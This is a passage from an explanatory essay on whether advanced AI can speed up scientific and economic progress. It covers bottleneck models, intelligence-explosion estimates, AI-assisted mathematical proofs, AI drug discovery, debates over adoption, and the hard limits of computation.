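If θ is zero or higher there is no ceiling at all.

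In this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With θ = −1, progress cannot become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of the tasks that people do now, however intelligent it is. If machines took over 80 per cent of those tasks, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines to reach that speed. Jones therefore expects the gain to differ between fields. In pure mathematics and software design, almost every task is thinking, so a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously. The gain might be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

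Even the lowest of Jones's ceilings would make people much richer over time. It would multiply productivity growth by 1.44, raising it from 1.8 per cent a year to about 2.6 per cent. Jones calculates that people would then be about 50 times as rich after 150 years. At the old rate, they would be about 15 times as rich.

### Where θ comes from

The value of −1 comes from Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), who studied teams of scientists and inventors. They scored each person by how often others cited that person's work, and checked which average of the members' scores best predicted the citations of the team's papers or patents. The best predictor was typically close to the harmonic average. If two authors have scores of 10 and 90, for example, their joint paper does about as well as one by two authors who each score 18 (the harmonic average), rather than 50 (the ordinary average). Jones reports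 that θ was below zero in all the hundreds of fields they analysed, and about −1 in the median field.

Jones acknowledges that the study of these teams varied the people and not the machines. He thinks the same method applies to both, but even if it does, it could give a different value of θ for machines. Scientists differ from each other far less than a person differs from a machine that thinks a million times as fast, and a curve that fits a narrow range of inputs can be badly wrong far outside it. Co-authors can also compensate for each other in ways that a thinker cannot compensate for a missing telescope, which suggests that the bottleneck between thought and experiment is stronger than θ = −1. On the other hand, a good enough mind might redesign a project so that it no longer needs the slow task, which would make the bottleneck weaker. The estimate could be wrong in either direction,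 and the table shows how much that matters.

Jones has rougher evidence that bottlenecks are strong. Over about fifty years, the computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of around 10¹⁷, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy does not seem to be improving much faster than before. These examples show how little is gained when machines do a few tasks almost perfectly, but they are weaker evidence about machines that could do most tasks.

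### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu find a similar ceiling for the economy's output. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which needs bodies, machines or someone present. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares the limit to one in baseball, where a player with an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls because an arm can move only so fast.

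If *P* is the output of the physical sector and *I* that of the intelligence sector, total output is

*Y* = (τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight of the physical sector and ρ does the same job as Jones's θ. When ρ is negative and *P* stays fixed, output levels off as *I* grows, and extra intelligence ends up adding nothing. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. Their main value for ρ is about −0.67. If the two sectors have equal weight and start at the same size, infinite intelligence then raises output to 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times its starting level. If ρ is above zero, so that virtual products can readily replace physical ones, output has no ceiling.

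Nobody has measured ρ for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu took their value from studies of how easily US manufacturers replace workers with machines, so it is at least as uncertain as Jones's θ.

Jones's ceiling applies to the rate at which knowledge improves, while intelligence saturation limits what an economy can produce with a given amount of physical work and equipment. The saturation ceiling rises as people build more equipment, and doubling *P* doubles it. One reader of Kording's essay objected that a lack of intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back, in which case better AI would soon expand the physical sector too. Kording and Marinescu point out that the average industrial robot's price fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that this decline is slowing, while the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. But human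 engineers achieved those robot price cuts, and the objection is about what better engineers could do. Saturation therefore describes an economy well if its physical sector grows slowly, but it doesn't show that the sector has to grow slowly.

### When progress produces more intelligence

So far, intelligence has come from outside the model. AI research is different because it produces intelligence, which can then do more AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes a similar feedback in chip design, where better chips power the tools that engineers use to design the next ones. That feedback did not lead to explosive progress, so the question is how strong feedback must be to cause it.

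Let *r* be the number of times that the performance of AI software doubles when the total research on it doubles. If AI systems do the research, each doubling of their performance also doubles the pace of research. Each doubling of performance then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year. If *r* is 2, the second takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and an endless series of doublings fits into 3.4 years. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* is ½, each takes twice as long as the last, and the tenth takes 512 years. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which each doubling took half as long as the last, assumed that improvements never get harder to find.

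Forethought, a research organisation, argues that *r* may well be above 1. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it bases this on estimates from several kinds of software, in which doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance. It gives a "roughly even chance" to a feedback loop that speeds up without any new hardware. Forethought accepts that the loop must eventually level off, but expects this to happen only after much more progress. By one rough measure, training a language model takes 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn the same things. Closing that gap alone would take about seventeen doublings of efficiency.

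The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such growth is very unlikely to last (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024). He argues against a strong version of the idea, in which machines come to exceed the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Reaching that point would take many rounds of improvement, and a high growth rate today is poor evidence about growth in the later rounds. For example, in 1960 researchers fitted a curve to the accelerating growth of the world's population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. That year is now nearly over, and the population is a little over eight billion.

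Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. The easiest discoveries come first, and the remaining problems are inherently harder, for machine researchers as much as for human ones. By Amdahl's law, a single step that nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole process can go, and there are many such candidates, from mining materials to building chip factories. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in players' ratings.

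This last argument is weaker than it looks. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad does have a fair reply, which is that anyone who claims intelligence is growing exponentially should say how to measure it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

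He makes a stronger point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who assumed that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. That is one observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available.

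Forethought and Thorstad agree that improvements get harder to find and that growth must eventually stop. They disagree about whether *r* stays above 1 through many doublings. Forethought's evidence comes from past doublings, and Thorstad denies that these are much of a guide to later ones. Neither can settle this with historical data, because there is none on AI systems that do most of the research on their own successors.

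### Two estimates from 2026

Two recent economic studies estimate how close AI research is to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines the feedback loop with bottlenecks like those in Jones's model. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and humans have to do the rest. At any moment the human tasks set a ceiling on the pace of research, equal to

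*L* / *h*^(1/(1 − σ))

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *h* is the share of tasks that only they can do, and σ, which Tadepalli puts at 0.61, measures how easily one task can replace another. Halving *h* raises this ceiling about six times. Bottlenecks therefore do not rule out an explosion, as long as AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough.

The available computing power must also supply enough AI labour to reach the higher ceiling. In the model, an explosion requires both returns to be above 1, meaning that each doubling of total research must more than double both the ceiling and the AI labour from a given computer. Tadepalli estimates that it doubles the ceiling 3.45 times but the AI labour only 1.07 times, and the second figure could plausibly be anything from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that allowed for these uncertainties, an explosion happened 49 per cent of the time.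 The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new systems, and including them could only add ways for the loop to stall.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure AI ability on an index of test results. They estimate that each extra point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. Since companies began to use AI agents for programming, the gain has been about 9 per cent a point, below that threshold but rising. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation tentative. Among other uncertainties, estimates of how fast AI software improves range from 1.5 times to 10 times a year.

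They also describe how an acceleration could start and then fade. If AI is good at improving some parts of its own software and poor at others, progress would speed up until the neglected parts became the bottleneck. Or the acceleration might stay narrow, if AI became much better at improving algorithms but not at the work that matters to the rest of the economy.

### A century of progress in a decade

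Forethought also makes an argument that does not depend on a feedback loop. It estimates that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year companies run 2.5 times as much hardware and each unit does ten times as much work. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Once the two are equal, the combined total will grow at nearly the AI rate. Forethought calculates that a 600-fold increase in research effort over ten years would produce a century's worth of progress, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold.

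Forethought accepts that experiments and equipment would slow this down, and so raises the amount of thinking required to 10,000 times. Whether that is enough depends on how thinking and equipment combine. A modelling note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the amount of thinking to the power 0.7 and the amount of physical work and equipment to the power 0.3, and multiplies the two. This is the case θ = 0, which has no ceiling. With the same equipment, 10,000 times as much thinking gives 10,000^0.7, or about 630 times as much research, which is more than the 600 times needed. With Jones's θ of −1 and the same 70 per cent share for thinking, *f* is 0.3, and even unlimited thinking multiplies research by at most (1/0.3)², or about 11. Whether a century of progress fits into a decade therefore depends on a small difference in θ, whose value is uncertain.

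Forethought gives some reasons for optimism that do not depend on the formula. Researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could get far more out of each experiment, and scarce equipment would become more valuable, so people would build more of it. Forethought also argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for none in medicine. Jones disagrees, because people need many different things and do best when all of them improve. He thinks bottlenecks hold back each field, and then the economy that combines the fields. He seems right if progress means better lives, since new theorems do not make up for an untreatable disease, but Forethought has a better case if progress means the number of discoveries.

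AI research has its own physical bottleneck, the computing power needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the effect of this bottleneck depends on whether researchers can replace experiments with thought. If they easily can, a shortage of computing power won't stop an intelligence explosion, but it might if more thought is of little use without more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the paper's findings inconclusive.

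### How fast and how far

Jones's ceilings apply to how fast people make progress, not to how far they eventually get. If research budgets stay constant, a permanent speed-up of 2.25 times would let people make in 44 years the discoveries that would otherwise have taken 100. A speed-up of 225 times would let them make the same discoveries in about five months.

If research effort would have grown anyway, the benefit is smaller. At 4 per cent growth a year, effort multiplies by 2.25 in about 21 years, so a one-off 2.25-fold speed-up never puts the world more than about 21 years ahead of where it would have been. Even the 225-fold speed-up gives a lead of at most about 140 years. The lead can keep growing only if intelligence keeps increasing, through a feedback loop or in some other way.

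Jones assumes that humans can do every research task, so his model cannot be used to test whether greater intelligence would reach something that people could not. That assumption builds in the weak claim, that intelligence only brings the same results sooner. If there are ideas no human could have, the model omits them and its ceilings are too low.

A fading feedback loop may level off, or it may keep producing progress without limit, but ever more slowly. Suppose that each generation of AI improves the next by 10 per cent, then 9 per cent, then 8.1 per cent, with each gain nine-tenths of the last. AI would never reach 2.7 times its starting level. In the model of Bloom and colleagues, progress slows down but eventually passes every level. Early data could look much the same in both cases.

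Engineers sometimes know that a limit is close. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so its efficiency on that chip can at most double. An intelligence explosion would help researchers reach such a limit sooner, but it wouldn't raise the limit. If *r* stayed at 2, performance would become infinite after 3.4 years. No real computer can achieve that, so *r* would have to fall below 1 before then.

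## Where has artificial intelligence sped up progress, and where has it not?

In Jones's model, unlimited intelligence speeds up a field enormously if nearly all its work is thinking, and much less if it depends on experiments. AI is now capable enough to test that prediction roughly. Mathematics is the natural place to start because mathematicians don't need laboratories, patients or permission to do their work.

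### The Navier–Stokes problem

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**

where **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and **f** is any outside force per unit of mass. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side is the forces on it, so this is Newton's second law. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. The alternative is that it can "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven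 Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) contains a proof that blowup can happen, meaning that a fluid's speed can become infinite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks, so that its energy stays finite. The equation can be used to calculate the force that would produce any chosen motion. It is hard to find a motion whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth, because the other terms in the equation must grow enormously and still almost cancel.

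AI agents, which are copies of a model that can run code and send each other messages, did the work. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find one that doesn't. They also set some easier problems, and a group of nearly 100 agents solved one of these, the blowup question for a fluid without viscosity (the Euler equations), in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

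The winning group had about 10,000 agents. If all of them worked for the full 88 hours, they put in about 880,000 hours, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 440 years. The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 100 billion words. Someone talking at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need over 5,000 years to say that much. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

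So Navier–Stokes is a poor test of intelligence alone, because the agents also put in as much work as a whole research field might in decades. The Euler result is better evidence. A hundred agents worked for 50 hours each, which is 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. Even if each agent wrote twelve times as fast as a person talks, about the average on Navier–Stokes, that comes to only 30 working years. Specialists had surely spent longer than that on the Euler problem without solving it, but the agents could read what those specialists had published.

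They may also have had less obvious help. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on a related problem with AI tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

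On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that blowup can happen without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof follows one of the paths experts expected. A computer first constructs an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Mathematicians therefore already had the general plan, and AI did much of the work of carrying it out.

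A dispute over a smaller result raises the same question about ideas and labour. In August 2026 an OpenAI model solved ten open problems. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most excited by one about the resources a certain calculation requires. Two readers objected that the proof only applied techniques that specialists had known for decades. Aaronson asked why, in that case, nobody had managed it in all the years the problem was famous. Both sides could be right, because people can have what they need for a discovery long before anyone puts it together, as with CRISPR.

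### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which mathematicians can extend to every complex number except *s* = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann guessed that at all its other zeros, the real part of *s* is exactly ½. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below any number *x* strays from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the estimate gives 78,628. If Riemann was right, the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

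Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6 per cent. Then, on the same day as the new Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge released a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says is probably more than people have ever written by hand. By the next day, independent mathematicians had used several checking programs to confirm that it proves the Riemann hypothesis.

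Few people expected this so soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Williams also reports that a panel of skilled forecasters put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10 per cent.

Human guidance still mattered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge spent months working with Claude. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Nobody knows how much of the success came from a better model and how much from Alpöge's months of work.

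It is also unclear whether people would have found a proof without AI. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof by hand, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. AI is evidently speeding up work on checking human proofs as well as searching for new ones.

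### What the proofs changed

These results ended two of the longest searches in mathematics, but so far they have removed few practical limits. Engineers were already using the Navier–Stokes equations and knew from experience where they worked. Tao (2026) wrote on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that an answer would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate. Mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true and had already explored its consequences in hundreds of papers and books.

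The larger benefit could come from new ideas in the proofs, but people have to understand the proofs to get those ideas. Tao ranked the November results by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take more than 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that something counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. On that definition, human understanding will always limit mathematics, however intelligent the machines are. But an engineer or programmer who only needs to know that a statement is true can rely on a check by Lean, a program that verifies proofs. And if the AI that found an idea can also use it on the next problem, mathematics could keep advancing while people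 catch up.

Mathematics also moved so fast because proofs are quick and inexpensive to check. An agent that makes a mistake in a proof harms nobody, and Lean rejects the mistake automatically. In most sciences, researchers have to test their ideas against the world, which is slower and costs more.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine because its experiments run on computers but still take time and money. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose such experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, to separate good judgement from fast programming.

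The model Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 experts' attempts on each task. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If a model can do the same work with 1/2.3 of the computing power, the best of these experts were at most 43 per cent efficient on these tasks, since a still better mind might need even less. That leaves much more room for improvement than there would be if human intelligence were close to its upper bound, as Chollet claims.

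By Amdahl's law, a research project as a whole gains less than this. If waiting for experiments takes half of its time, and the wait shrinks in proportion to the computing power used, the project finishes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2.3) = 1.4

times as fast. The tasks may also flatter the models, since an experiment on software usually gives a clear result and a researcher can repeat it at will. A biologist working with mice has neither advantage.

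### Drugs designed with AI

Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The company used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. It took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for safety studies, compared with four years for the same work in the Alzheimer's example above.

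The rest took longer. Insilico began the project in 2019 and a mid-stage trial in 2023, and the results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The trial had 71 patients, who took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and a larger trial could still show that the drug does not work.

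The drug needed 12 weeks to show an effect, but roughly two years passed between the start of the trial and the published results. Most of that time went on finding patients, carrying out hospital procedures, analysing data and publishing. These steps delayed this stage more than biology did, so organising them better might have saved more time than improving the drug.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) examined all AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials up to the end of 2023. In the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 per cent succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, but this figure is based on only about ten drugs. If the pattern is real, AI had become good at designing molecules that people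 can tolerate but had not yet improved biologists' understanding of which molecules would cure a disease.

### Adoption and profits

Most of the economy depends on people who do not develop AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article from December 2026, cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day.

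By August 2026, AI had solved famous problems in mathematics, but it had not increased the share of companies reporting an effect on their profits. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 37 per cent of companies surveyed saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. This figure does not measure the size of the effect, so the companies that benefit could be benefiting more each year.

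### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gap of this kind in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They call it "normal" because they expect people to adopt it as they adopted earlier general-purpose technologies, through a long chain of steps that better models cannot shorten much.

The chain from invention to social change has four stages, which Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. People learn to use the product and begin to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and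 that the last is the hardest to predict. US air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

The harm errors can cause explains many of these limits. A tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car that learns by crashing would kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor add that learning more about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and that societies should not allow these experiments to multiply as fast as AI could use them.

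They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. They do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because better design cannot remove a bottleneck outside the machine. They also wrote that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because the view concerns how fast AI affects the world, not how fast AI improves. By that standard, the proofs of 2026 are not evidence against them. Their position is consistent but hard to test except by waiting.

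In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan named some results that would change his mind. He said it would count against his thesis if skills learned in games and simulations carried over well to messier tasks. An agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even slowly and at great expense, would be "super convincing". Success in mathematics does not meet this test, because AI can practise extensively there and mistakes do little harm. Williams similarly suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding.

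### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors had already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These people opened a website, often without asking their employer.

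The 2026 figures give some support both to people who think AI is speeding up progress and to people who doubt it. Half of US employees now use AI at work, which is fast adoption for a new technology. But this has not yet led to widespread change. Fewer than a third of those users use AI every day, and most companies see no effect on profits.

The AI Futures Project also denies that learning to drive has to take decades. It argues that teenagers learn in a few months, so self-driving cars have been slow to develop because AI learned poorly from experience, and future AI could learn better. That is a good reply about learning, but companies also have to show that a car is safe. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of 300 million miles without a death would be e⁻³, or 5 per cent.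 A company that relied only on deaths would therefore need about 300 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that its car was at least as safe. A thousand cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take three years. A more intelligent driver would need just as many miles, although ten times as many cars would cut the wait to under four months, and data on minor crashes could reduce it further.

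A deeper disagreement is about whose adoption of AI matters. Alexander and his colleagues care mainly about AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies face little regulation and use their own models immediately, so AI could improve very quickly inside them while hospitals and law firms hardly changed. Cotra similarly told Narayanan that he asks when the last cautious user will adopt AI, while she asks where the first dramatic consequences will appear. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

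The AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligence could then help cut red tape elsewhere by influencing bureaucracies. But some rules exist to protect people. A superintelligence could get past such a rule by serving its purpose in another way, such as by proving a drug safe with fewer volunteers. Otherwise it would have to persuade or overrule the people who want the protection, which takes power as well as intelligence.

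### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting differs from chess, where a huge amount of calculation gives a decisive advantage, because skilled teams already extract almost all the useful information in the available data.

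Alexander and his colleagues reply that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing rewarded making the best possible forecasts, so it would be a strange coincidence if human ability stopped just short of the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and improves as tools do. This is a fair answer, but it changes the comparison. If the human team may use the best AI, an AI working alone can hardly ever beat that team by much.

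The Forecasting Research Institute compares people and models in an ongoing contest called ForecastBench. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best human forecasters scored 0.081, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and the best model scored 0.101. If the trend continued, models would catch up around November 2026, though the institute gave a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models matching the best forecasters would be consistent with the prediction. Only a clear lead over trained teams in geopolitical forecasting would refute it, since AI's gains in hurricane forecasting concern a different kind of problem.

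Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion looks weaker. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a human or a model tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. The model was more persuasive than the humans, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the listener money. This does not strictly refute the prediction, because the persuaders were not trained professionals and the listeners risked only small sums. But the study used a model that is now more than two years old, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect this kind of advantage.

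### Bottleneck or lack of time?

AI strong enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis has existed for less than a year. The figures from Jayatunga and colleagues stop at the end of 2023, so the ordinary success rate in the second stage is weak evidence of what current models can do. The lack of a cure designed by a 2026 model is also weak evidence, because nobody could have tested one yet.

The figures on profits are just as hard to interpret. Factory owners began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came mostly in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories around the motors. A flat 37 per cent is what one would expect if companies were early in a similar process with AI, or if AI had little to offer most of them, and one year of data is not enough to tell which.

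Other delays, such as the time patients must spend taking a drug, will remain even when everyone has had time to adapt. The first real test of the new models on drugs is still some years away. On the optimistic schedule for Alzheimer's disease, a project that began in December 2026 would finish in August 2030.

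## Which limits of mathematics and computation bind every mind?

Many supposed limits in mathematics were overcome in 2026. But mathematics also sets limits that no intelligence can remove, because a proof that something is impossible applies to any mind, however intelligent.

### Conjectured and proved limits

A limit is only a conjecture if experts believe in it because every attempt to pass it has failed. A proof of a limit must cover every possible method of a stated kind, including methods nobody has thought of. Computer scientists call a proven minimum number of steps for a task a lower bound. An algorithm, or step-by-step method, gives an upper bound by showing that a certain number of steps is enough.

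Sorting is a simple example of a lower bound. Ten exam papers can be in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. If a teacher sorts them by comparing two papers at a time, each comparison has two possible results, one of which leaves at least half of the remaining orders. Since 2²¹ is less than 3,628,800, 21 comparisons are not always enough, however intelligent the teacher is. For *n* papers the bound grows roughly as *n* log *n*, where log *n* is the number of times one can halve *n* before reaching 1 (about 20 for a million).

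This bound applies only to methods that compare papers. If the marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the teacher can lay out 101 trays and put each paper straight onto the right one, which takes one step per paper. Computer scientists call the set of permitted steps a model of computation. A lower bound applies to a mind only while that mind keeps to the model, just as Abbe's limit applies only to microscopes that light neighbouring points at the same time.

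### Programs that never stop

The halting problem is much harder to avoid. Programmers would like a tool that could always tell whether a program will finish or run for ever, but in 1936 Alan Turing proved that nobody can build one.

1. Suppose that a program H takes any program and any input, and always works out correctly whether the program would stop.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P would stop if its input were its own text. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, D stops at once.
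3. Run D on its own text. If H's answer is that D stops, D loops for ever. If H's answer is that D never stops, D stops.
4. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how clever H is or how much time and memory it has. It covers any AI that runs on a computer, and human minds too if, as Deutsch holds, every process is computable in principle.

A simple program can check the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. If H existed, it could settle the conjecture by determining whether this program stops, and it could settle every other question of this form the same way.

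Turing's proof shows that every attempt at a general test for whether programs stop will fail on some program. But a better reasoner might settle that program, so the proof does not identify one whose behaviour nobody could ever work out. In 2024 a group made up largely of amateurs finished working out the behaviour of every program for a very simple computer with five internal states. The longest-running program that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Among programs with six states, people found some whose behaviour depended on open problems in number theory.

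A stricter limit applies to what can be proved about some programs. Mathematicians have written a program for a computer of this type, with fewer than 750 states, that runs for ever if the usual axioms of mathematics are consistent. If they are, nobody can prove from those axioms that the program never stops. A mind could prove it from stronger axioms, but it would have to trust those axioms without proof, and it would then face another program of the same sort.

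The halting problem prevents very little in practice. Programmers only need to know whether their own programs stop, not whether every possible program does, and they have tools that often find the answer and otherwise report that they cannot. They can also guarantee that a program stops by writing every loop to run a fixed number of times. A real computer also has limited memory. With *m* bits it has only 2^*m* possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^*m* steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Someone could therefore settle the question by waiting, but the obstacle is time, because with 300 bits the wait might be 2³⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

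### How quickly the work grows

How long a task takes depends mainly on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. The last column of this table assumes a billion steps per second.

| Size *n* | *n* log *n* steps | *n*² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 100 | 1,024 | A millionth of a second |
| 20 | 86 | 400 | about a million | A thousandth of a second |
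| 50 | 282 | 2,500 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 664 | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

On the 2ⁿ task, a computer a thousand times as fast could only handle size 60 in the time the old one took for size 50, because ten more doublings multiply the work by about a thousand. A better algorithm, if one exists, can help far more than adding machines, which makes algorithms a good example of what intelligence can achieve beyond effort alone.

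### The fastest way to multiply

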